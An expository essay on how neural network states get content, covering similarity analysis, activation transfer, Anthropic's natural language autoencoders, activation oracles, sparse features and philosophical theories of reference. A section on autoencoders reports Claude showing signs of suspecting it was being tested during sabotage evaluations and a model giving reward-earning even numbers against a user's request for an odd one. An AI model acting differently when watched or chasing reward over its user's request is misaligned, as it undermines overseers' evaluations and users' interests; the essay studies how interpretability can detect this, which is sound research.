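Neuroscientists now use a similar method, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with each other and with networks. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, traces its mathematics to earlier work on artificial networks. Researchers show a subject a set of pictures, record the brain activity for each one, and calculate how much the activity differs between each pair. This gives them a table like the one for the cat, the dog and the suitcase. They then do the same for another brain or a network, and check how well the two tables correlate.

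Researchers can't match the voxels in a brain scan one by one with the units of a network, but they can compare a table of similarities among the brain's responses with a table of similarities among the network's activations. Such a table "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons", as Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) put it in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*. The result still depends on the researchers' choices. Kieval describes a study of visual cortex in which the difference between faces and bodies almost disappeared from the table when the researchers included 10,000 voxels.

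A more serious problem is that two systems can have similar tables even though they respond to different things. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, imagine one system that registers how objects reflect light and another that registers their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from light bulbs in both, so the two systems' tables would match for a set of pictures like this.

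The researchers then produced the effect in real networks. They trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories, and another to sort the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. The second network sorted the marked photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on unmarked ones, so it had learned to rely entirely on the pixel. The researchers had put the pixels close together for categories that were similar in the ordinary network. On marked photographs, the two networks' similarity tables matched about as well as those of two ordinary networks. The match was much weaker when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's similarities.

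Brain recordings gave similar results. A network that relied on a small patch in each picture matched activity in monkeys' visual cortex as well as an ordinary network did. The researchers matched human brain scans just by placing the pixels for animate things near one another, and those for faces closer still, without copying any similarities from the brain. They do not show that hidden clues of this kind explain any published result, but real photographs contain many of them. Dogs and cats, for example, resemble each other in colour and texture as well as in shape.

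The pixel network is a good counterexample to the claim that similarity structure on a given set of inputs fixes content. It is hard to believe that a network that ignores everything but one pixel represents dogs. Someone who identifies content with similarity structure could reply that the structure must include all possible inputs, and the two networks do have different similarity structures on unmarked photographs. This reply avoids the counterexample but makes the claim much harder to test, since researchers can only try some of the inputs.

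### Symmetrical structures

Even if two networks had the same similarity structure for every possible input, that structure might not determine what their states represent. Suppose a network has three states, *p*, *q* and *r*. The distance from *p* to *q* is 1, from *q* to *r* is 1, and from *p* to *r* is 2. These distances fit if *p*, *q* and *r* represent temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees, but they fit equally well if the states represent 30, 20 and 10. The distances alone therefore don't determine whether *p* represents 10 degrees or 30.

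More symmetrical structures can be matched to contents in more ways. Four states at the corners of a square can be matched to the four corners of a square field in eight ways. Five states that are all equally far apart can be matched to five equally different colours in 120 ways.

A structure without symmetry avoids this problem. If the distance from *q* to *r* were 2 and the distance from *p* to *r* were 3, the states could be matched to 10, 20 and 40 degrees in only one way. A large network with thousands of states is unlikely to be perfectly symmetrical. But the same distances would also fit three towns on a straight road, 10, 20 and 40 miles from the coast. So an asymmetrical structure may settle which state goes with which temperature if the states represent temperatures, but it doesn't settle whether they do.

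The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog still wouldn't be representing asteroids. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that philosophers have worried about this problem since at least 1928, when Max Newman raised it in a paper.

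### Whether models converge on one structure

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's theory that imperfect appearances reflect a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain that Huh's group measured how similarly a model treats the two inputs in a pair, then compared these similarities between models. The similarities agreed more closely between larger and more capable models, even when one was trained on text and the other on images. Huh's group suggested that the models were all approximating the same reality.

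Later tests mostly support a weaker claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly by chance. According to Landau and Keren, correcting for this removed many of the reported effects, but not the agreement about which inputs are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares 204 pairs of models and finds that the corrected agreement weakens as the similarities are required to match more closely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the hypothesis claims a very strong kind of agreement, but its evidence comes from overlap between neighbours, one of the weakest kinds. For example, two models could both place cats next to dogs but place them at different distances from suitcases.

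*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) confirms that newer, more capable text and image models agree more closely with each other if the image captions are clean and informative. But a text model and an image model still agree much less than two text models or two image models do.

One result seems to count against convergence altogether, but it may reflect the measure more than the models. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.86 for similarity, while trained ones scored 0.61. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, used the same measure and found an even larger gap in the same direction for one pair of models, apparently because a few units with huge activations distorted the score. With a measure of shared neighbours, the trained models scored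 three to six times as high as the untrained ones.

Models seem to converge to some extent, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence "overwhelming", though it finds no consensus about what they are converging on. Even perfect convergence would not settle what the models represent. As Landau and Keren argue, a match between two models can't explain why a state represents dogs rather than, say, dogs and badly lit horses.

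In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues used the shared structure to translate embeddings, the lists of numbers that some models produce for whole texts. Their method converts one model's embeddings into another's without needing any text that both models have embedded. This suggests that the structures are too irregular to match in many different ways, which makes the problem of symmetry less serious in practice. But the translation matches the models with each other, not with the world. Someone can use it to learn what an unfamiliar model's embeddings are about only if they already know what the other model's embeddings are about.

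### Correspondences that a system uses

Williams considers whether structural correspondences could still be part of what gives a language model's states their content. In a structural correspondence, relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside the system. For example, rats have cells that become active in particular places, and the cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Because such correspondences are easy to find, most philosophers who appeal to them add that the system must use the correspondence, and that this use must help explain the system's success.

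This means first that the system's processing must respond to the relation. If the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, their shades might happen to match something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain would respond to the shades. This is also why rescaling a unit did no harm in network A, whose output depended on a weighted sum of the activations and did not use the distances.

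Some language models seem to use relations between activations. Williams describes an experiment in which Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a model asked for Poland's capital added a list of numbers to its activation, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same list as the model was about to say "China", it tended to say "Beijing" instead. The addition had no effect in 37% of cases. This is good evidence that the model uses one kind of relation, the difference between two activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses distances in general.

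The system's success must also depend on how well its states match the outside things. This is harder to establish for models that deal only with text. In one study that Williams discusses, the activations for colour words partly mirrored the similarities between the colours, but perhaps only because people use words for similar colours in similar ways. If the model succeeds because it has captured how people use the words, the match with the colours is a side effect. To decide between these explanations, we need to know what counts as success for the model, and Williams looks for the answer in how it was trained.

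### Moving an activation into another model

A more direct test than comparing similarities is to put A's activations into B. Someone who knows that the two units are swapped can change A's (3, 1) to (1, 3) first, and B will then answer "cat". Researchers have tried something similar with much larger models, where they first have to learn the conversion.

Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to convert activations from one language model into those of another. For each of three pairs of models, the converted activation for a question the network had not seen was closest to the second model's activation for that question 45% to 50% of the time, with 20 questions to choose from. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time.

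The converted activation was then put into the second model while it was writing an answer. For one pair of models, the text matched the original question in 7 of 30 attempts, compared with none when the activation came from a different question. For the other two pairs, there were no matches in 30 attempts. Good conversion scores therefore did not guarantee that the activation would have the right effect.

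Even the successes were only approximate. Given the activation for "What is the square of 9?", the model wrote about the area of a triangle, and given the one for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the experiment transferred a vehicle but not its meaning. That caution is appropriate for 7 successes in 30, but the mistakes don't look random. Something about arithmetic, or about counting the parts of a thing, seems to have transferred.

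*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a more precise transfer. For each word, the researchers found the list of numbers that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word when added to its activation. Because these lists are defined by their effects, comparing them avoids the problem that (3, 1) has different effects in A and B. The lists from language and vision models mostly matched after the researchers applied the same rotation to all of them. The researchers also took a word's list from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to the activations for one region of an image in a model that handles both text and images. The model then named a different object in that region but not in any other.

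The transfer is better evidence of shared content than any similarity score, because the transferred numbers had roughly the same effect in both models. People could still disagree about what that content is. Someone who thinks the text-only model represents cats and someone who thinks it represents only the word "cat" would both expect the transfer to make the other model say "cat".

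## An activation translated into English: what a successful reading shows

Moving an activation from one model to another can show that both use the numbers in a similar way, but not what the numbers represent. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which describes a method for translating activations into English. The method is named after autoencoders, networks that convert an input into another form and are trained to recover the input from it. Here the other form is a short English text.

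### From numbers to words and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. The target is the copy whose activations the researchers want to understand. The verbalizer receives a single activation from the target in place of a word and generates a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and produces a list of numbers.

To measure the error, the researchers subtract each reconstructed number from the original, square the differences and add them up. Training adjusts the weights of the verbalizer and the reconstructor to reduce this error. The reconstructor learns directly from its mistakes, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of text that lead to small errors.

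The fraction of variance explained puts the error on a standard scale:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that ignores the text and always gives the mean activation scores 0. For example, the activations (3, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 6) have a mean of about (2, 3.7), and their squared distances from it add up to 18.7. If every reconstructed number were off by 1, the squared errors would add up to 6, and the score would be 1 − 6/18.7, or about 0.68. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

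The formula for these scores compares only numbers, so the scores do not mean that 60% to 80% of the statements in the texts are true. Because the scores are below 1, the texts also miss some of what distinguishes one activation from another, so two different activations could have the same text. The verbalizer also picks its words partly at random, so an activation does not fix its text.

### Keeping the text readable

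The squared error doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, so the verbalizer could write gibberish as long as the reconstructor had learned to decode it. The researchers discourage this in two ways.

One is a warm start before the main training. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 text that broke off partway and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answers from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the answers. The warm start alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In early experiments without it, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as their scores rose.

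The other is a Kullback–Leibler penalty applied during the main training. It is zero if the verbalizer gives every possible next word the same probability as it did after the warm start, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more.

A readable text could still contain a hidden code, for instance in the order of its points. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the points, paraphrased them or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words ordinarily mean.

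But a text can have a clear meaning and still be wrong. In one example from Anthropic, the verbalizer's output described the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the target's input, which did not contain it. Such mistakes did not become rarer as training went on. The verbalizer was right more often about general themes than about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the readings for several neighbouring words.

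### From a rabbit to a mouse

In the best-known test of the method, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text for the line break, where the model had not yet written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit several times.

This could have been a good guess. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it might have worked out the likely rhyme from an activation that carried information only about the carrot. To find out, the researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the researchers subtracted the original one from the edited one to get a difference, *d*. They then added *d*, suitably scaled, to the target's real activation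 *h* at the line break:

new activation = *h* + α‖*h*‖ · *d*/‖*d*‖

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*, so α = 0.5 means the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength or higher, the model no longer wrote "rabbit". The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some other lines were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

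Adding a difference to the activation preserves whatever the text failed to capture. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, the rhyme in Opus 4.6 did not change. The same replacement did change the rhyme in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

A high reconstruction score shows that a text contains enough information to recover much of an activation. The rhyme experiment shows that the target uses some of this information when selecting its words. Decoding a brain scan doesn't show that the brain uses the decoded information unless researchers also change the brain activity.

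However, a push towards mice might make a model write "mouse" whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. Instructions implied that Opus 4.6 would earn a reward for even numbers, and then a user asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random push. The edit can't have worked just by making a word more likely, since the model's answers contained neither "reward" nor "penalty". But the original behaviour depended on small details of the instructions, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

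### Identifying an activation without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a text can identify the right activation and still contain a false claim about it. They imagine a text that describes a certain state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough for the reconstructor to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. When such a claim does affect the score, it is because its words move the reconstruction closer to the activation or further away, not because the claim is true or false.

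The imaginary tingle that differs for every thought would identify thoughts in the same way. Someone with a complete list of which tingle accompanies which thought could tell from Ana's tingle that she was thinking about the cat behind the suitcase, even though the tingle itself is not about cats.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues may be weaker evidence against the objection than it first seems. They deleted single claims from the verbalizer's texts and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but deleting a false claim on the right topic also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. One such false claim was that a passage about Korean historical records mentions a particular chronicle. As Šekrst and Geld point out, one would expect this pattern if the reconstructor relies on words close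 to the topic, whether or not the claims are true. All the deleted claims were also about the target's input, so the experiment did not test claims about what the target was doing.

The best reply to the objection comes from the experiments that changed the target's behaviour. The text about the couplet implied that the model was going to use "rabbit", and editing the text to say "mouse" made the model use a different word. Šekrst and Geld answer that "mouse" only picks out a different activation, and that the researchers learned what the activation does by watching the model's output, not from the reconstruction score.

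Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, but the procedure they recommend gives defenders of the method most of what they need. A researcher can edit one claim in a text, check whether the reconstruction changes, and then see whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts. Anthropic's researchers also looked for other evidence in their case studies. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages, and the verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

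Changing an activation tests a claim about it only if the claim predicts what the change will do. "The model plans to rhyme with rabbit" and "the word rabbit is on the tip of the model's tongue" both predict that editing the activation from rabbit to mouse will change the line's ending. Choosing between them would require a test on which their predictions differ, such as whether the earlier words of the line also change to lead up to a mouse.

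### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations along with a question about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the remaining examples, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

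Oracles can sometimes find information that isn't in the target's input. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, the targets had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracle received activations from a sentence that gave only a person's name. It correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for three openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

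But oracles also answer when they have little information. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrongly and were not trained to express uncertainty. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such answers are invented, using 250 one-sentence summaries of medical notes, each naming a patient. When asked for the name, an activation oracle invented one 99% of the time. Two other systems trained to answer questions did so 87% and 90% of the time.

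Zhao and colleagues also tried reconstructing the original sentence from the activation and having a separate model answer questions using only the reconstruction. This method invented names 10% of the time but gave the right name only 3% of the time, so it avoided mistakes mostly by leaving the name out.

An invented name comes from the system that reads the activation rather than the activation itself. Any other text about an activation also depends partly on the weights of the model that wrote it. Questions make the problem worse because they suggest answers. If someone asks an oracle whether the target took a user for a Russian speaker, the question may influence a "yes" more than the activation does. A verbalizer's mention of Russian is stronger evidence if it comes without being asked about it.

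### More features than units

Other tools try to break an activation down into features, meaning patterns of numbers that tend to appear with something in the input, such as a mention of a bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use "feature" both for the pattern and for what it represents, which confuses the vehicle with the content.

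It would be convenient if each unit stood for one feature, but single units often respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by having each unit take part in many of them. For example, a layer with two units might have three features:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | −0.5 | 0.87 |
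| Paris | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 takes part in all three features, so a label for that unit alone would be misleading. Even both units together don't determine which features are active. The activation (1, 0) could be the cat feature at strength 1, or the cat feature at strength 2 with rain and Paris each at strength 1, because the rain and Paris patterns add up to (−1, 0).

A sparse autoencoder makes this choice by favouring explanations with few features. In the example, it would choose cats alone. It converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then approximately reconstructs the activation from that list. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a study of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the list had 34 million places, with only about 100 in use at a time. Just under half of the places seemed to have an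 understandable meaning.

An activation therefore fixes which features are present only if we also assume a set of possible features and a preference for using few of them. Researchers have to choose how many features to allow, and when they allow more, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues doubt there is a single correct division. They think different divisions may be useful for different purposes, just as biologists study both organs and cells.

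### Whether a label is as coarse as a sensation

A person or a language model labels a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and noting what they have in common. The best-known feature from the Claude study is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge". When the researchers strengthened it, the model's responses mentioned the bridge constantly. Even this label isn't exact, because the feature sometimes responds to other bridges.

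A more precise label still wouldn't show what the model represents about the bridge, just as a picture of a suitcase doesn't show what Ana is thinking about it. The feature could be present whether the model is processing the claim that the bridge is red or that it is closed. Adding labels such as "red" and "closed" would distinguish these two claims. But labels, like sensations, would not distinguish "the cat is behind the suitcase" from "the suitcase is behind the cat", because both could have the same labels.

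But two activations with the same labels can differ in their numbers. Chalmers describes research on how models represent which things go together. When a model processes a text saying that Greg lives in Italy and someone else lives in France, the parts of its activations for "Greg" and "Italy" match in a way that lets researchers work out that the two belong together. A list of the labels "Greg", "Italy" and "France" would not show which country Greg lives in.

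### Finding a concept and finding a belief

Chalmers uses "propositional interpretability" to mean finding which claims a model represents and what attitude it takes towards them, as distinct from finding which concepts it is using. The concepts of killing and of humans could both be active in a model that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole claim may not be enough, because a model could represent the claim that a war has begun as a fact, as a goal or as an assumption for the sake of argument. Chalmers uses "belief" and "goal" in a loose sense that doesn't require a mind, and he thinks even a thermostat has a goal.

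Many current tools find only concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*), for example, describe the Jacobian lens as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences, so they can at least express claims and attitudes, but it is harder to know whether they get the attitudes right.

For example, Anthropic's researchers used the verbalizer to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. In a test of whether Claude would do damage, such as deleting important files, while writing code, they found these signs 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test. They found them less than 1% of the time in ordinary conversations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to reduce the signs.

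But among 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about how to design tests. Claude would be expected to represent the concept of a test in those sessions whether or not it believed it was being tested. Šekrst and Geld make the related point that a state that registered only how artificial a prompt sounds would also have become weaker with the realistic prompts.

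The experiment with even and odd numbers has the same ambiguity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take it as evidence about what the model believed would earn a reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit might instead have changed how the model represented its instructions, or just made it more likely to give odd numbers.

A further experiment could rule out the last possibility. Suppose the model were instructed to earn as *little* reward as possible. It should now choose even numbers if the edit made it believe that even numbers led to a penalty, but still choose odd numbers if the edit merely made it more inclined to give them. This test relies on the principle that a system tends to do what would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. Chalmers considers this principle part of what belief and desire are.

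### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully explain how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change at Google DeepMind.

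One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what the models write. Lindsey therefore thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, test and use tools that inspect activations directly. Natural language autoencoders are one such tool, and Anthropic used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. When it published the method in May, Anthropic said it tried to confirm findings from the texts by other means before fully trusting them.

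This caution is sensible, especially when a tool finds nothing. Researchers can test a verbalizer's mention of a hidden plan by editing the text and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They can't run this test when the text mentions no plan, even though a plan may still be in the part of the activation that the text leaves out.

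## The word "tree" in a language model: whether training and use fix content

A model trained only on text has had no contact with trees, so an activation that seems to be about trees may only be about the word "tree". Putnam raised a similar doubt in the first chapter of *Reason, truth and history* (1981), where he described a machine that talks about apples as well as a person does but has no senses or limbs. He denied that the machine refers to apples or to anything else.

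Perception and action connect people's talk about apples to apples. Seeing an apple can lead someone to say "I see an apple", and saying "I'm going to buy some apples" can lead to buying some. The machine's sentences lead only to other sentences. If apples ceased to exist, it would go on producing the same sentences, and two such machines could keep exchanging sentences after the rest of the world had disappeared. Its programmers had presumably seen apples, but Putnam thought this link was too weak for its words to refer to apples.

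### Which of Putnam's premises still hold

Many current systems have something like senses and limbs. They accept images as well as text, search the web, run programs and sometimes control robots.

A text-only model without tools fits Putnam's description better. If every tree disappeared after its training ended, it would go on writing about trees until someone told it they were gone. But a person shut in a library would do the same, and that person's words would still refer to trees.

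Other people also connect a language model to the world much more strongly than they connected Putnam's machine. People wrote much of a model's training text because of things they had seen and done. If leaves had always been blue, the text would have been different, and so would the weights.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, final version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that senses and limbs are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out, but the model never learns from the robot's successes or failures. They conclude that the robot adds nothing to what the model's states represent. Putnam might disagree, since the robot lets the model's sentences lead to actions. The dispute is partly about whether content depends on a system's present connections or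 on its past.

### Identical models with different histories

To separate training from use, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM". Its random starting weights are, by coincidence, identical to the weights another model reached through normal training. The name comes from Davidson's story, retold by Landau and Keren, in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates a perfect copy of a person.

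The trained model and a model that got the same weights by chance compute the same activations for every input and answer questions about trees equally well. If their contents differ, neither the weights nor the activations fix content.

People may have no firm opinion about the lucky model, so a case in which both networks have ordinary histories is helpful. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a network called SmartCredit, which turns about 100,000 numbers about a loan applicant into a score between 1 and 1,000. An applicant named Lucie gets 550. Suppose another company trained a network to predict wear in jet engines from sensor readings, and it happened to end up with the same weights. If an engine produces the same list of numbers as Lucie's application, the second network also gives 550, but this is surely a claim about the engine, not about Lucie's finances.

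### Causal chains through human speakers

Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's output is about credit risk because of the network's causal history. They think existing theories that explain content by causal history are modelled too closely on humans, and they try to remove the parts that apply only to people.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think that the existing theories work fairly well. They imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence that wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano even though the one thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead. The word refers to Peano because Luke got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If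 ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, their marks would not refer to anyone, because they would have no such history.

A language model could have learned "Peano" from the same sentence as Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that its lack of experience is no obstacle, and that what matters is whether it belongs to the community that uses the word. They do not claim to prove that it does. A defender of Putnam could add that Luke has seen and handled many other things, and that this may be why he can join a community of speakers.

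On this view, the lucky model's word "tree" does not refer to trees at first, because no speaker has passed the word on to it. A single question about trees might change that, since Luke needed only one sentence. But Luke could not have used the name without reading that sentence, whereas the lucky model could already write about trees before anyone mentioned them.

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that models can inherit reference from human speakers but objects that a causal chain doesn't explain how the inherited connection guides what a model does.

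### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to connect history with what happens inside the model. They want to explain how lists of numbers can be about things in the world, whether or not anyone interprets them, which they call the vector grounding problem. They answer that a state must carry information about the thing, perhaps indirectly, and that evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive. Similarly, an activation can have the function of tracking something, and it misrepresents that thing when it fails to track it.

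Language models usually go through two stages of training. In pre-training they learn to predict the next word of a text, and in fine-tuning they learn to give answers that people prefer. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning rewards a model for correctly saying that larches, unlike most conifers, lose their needles in winter. If an internal state survives because it helps the model get such facts right, its function depends on what larches are like, not just on which words tend to follow "larch".

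They argue more tentatively that pre-training can be enough in limited domains. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. It developed activations that encoded which squares were "mine", "yours" or empty. When researchers changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to fit, which shows that the network uses the encoding. However, the moves so far determine the position of every piece, so the activations may represent a complicated fact about the written record rather than a board.

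The lucky model has never undergone selection, so on this theory its states represent nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to change this. They also consider a model that was only pre-trained but happened to end up with the weights of a fine-tuned model. It would have whatever content pre-training can provide, but not the content the other model gets from fine-tuning.

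Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model has content, since it contributes relatively little to the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate, since simple animals have states with content and an impressive system might have none.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues in its abstract that pre-trained models represent how often words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects their states towards human beliefs, not towards the world. For example, if most of the people who rated the answers thought that larches were evergreen, training would reward the false answer. The argument seems right when a person's opinion is the only test of an answer, but it is less convincing when success depends on the world, as when a program must run or a robot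 must pick up a cup. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training selects internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) bases the functions of a system's parts on what people use the system for, not on how it was trained. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, any part that helps by carrying information about trees has the function of carrying that information, even if nobody knows the part exists. Roman concrete, for example, lasts in seawater because its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. On this view, forming those plates was the minerals' function, although the Romans didn't know the plates existed.

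This view treats the lucky model and the trained one alike if people use them for the same purpose. It also fits research practice, since researchers trying to prevent a model's mistakes want to know what its states do now. But it makes content depend on human intentions, so a model that nobody designed or used would represent nothing, however well it responded to its surroundings.

### Conceptual role and structure

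Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, hold that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. People could recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one larger than a house, because they know how stamps are connected with payment, letters and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill infer that one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell what it means, because its training data or design alone is not enough.

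These relations are the same in the trained model and the lucky one, so the two models' contents should be the same too. But SmartCredit and the engine network also share the same relations as each other, so by this reasoning their contents should match as well. Piantadosi and Hill partly answer this problem by treating reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role. SmartCredit and the engine network could then share everything except what their states refer to, much as Oscar and his Twin Earth double share narrow content.

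Structural correspondence alone can't distinguish the trained model from the lucky one either, since their activations mirror relations among trees equally well. Philosophers who also require that the correspondence come from learning may distinguish them.

| What fixes content | Does the lucky model represent trees? |
| --- | --- |
| Causal chains through speakers | Not at first, but perhaps once people talk to it about trees |
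| Functions acquired in training | Not until it has some further training |
| What people use the system for | Yes, if they use it to answer questions about trees |
| Conceptual role | As much as the trained model does, apart from reference |
| Structural correspondence alone | As much as the trained model does |

### An argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that words have meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the right intentions.

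Their first premise starts from ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention determines what she said, even though her listeners reasonably understood something else. The same goes for pronouns and words like "tall". They extend the point to every word, because any string of sounds could have belonged to a different language. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada, so a speaker's intention must settle which variety of English they are speaking.

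To support the second premise, they argue that text gives a model no information about the things words refer to, and that the way models process information doesn't give them the required attitudes either. They add that people can still learn truths from what a model writes, even though it is meaningless.

Luke's case limits how much the first premise can require. He intends to talk about whoever proved arithmetic incomplete, which was Gödel, but he refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that reference doesn't depend on such a rich intention. Perhaps a speaker must intend to use a word as others do, but it is less obvious that a model lacks an equivalent of that intention. Grindrod replies more directly that words belong to an existing language, so a model's words could be meaningful even if the model had no mental states.

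Neither reply explains what would settle which kind of bat a model was writing about. But a model's activation for an ambiguous word varies with the surrounding text. Suppose the activation for "bat" led a model to write about wings, and editing that activation made it write about cricket instead. The activation would then do much of what Sita's intention does to settle which kind of bat is meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could deny that the activation is an intention, but they would need to explain why only an intention can settle this.

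### Quus for a trained network

Like a person, a network learns from a finite number of examples. Suppose its training covers every sum in which both numbers are below 57. These 57 × 57 = 3,249 sums leave 6,751 other sums of numbers below 100. If an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 198, the training examples fit 199^6,751 different rules (a number with more than 15,000 digits), including addition and quus.

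After training, the weights determine which rule the network computes, provided it always gives its most probable answer. They fix its answer to every sum it can take as input, including sums nobody ever gives it.

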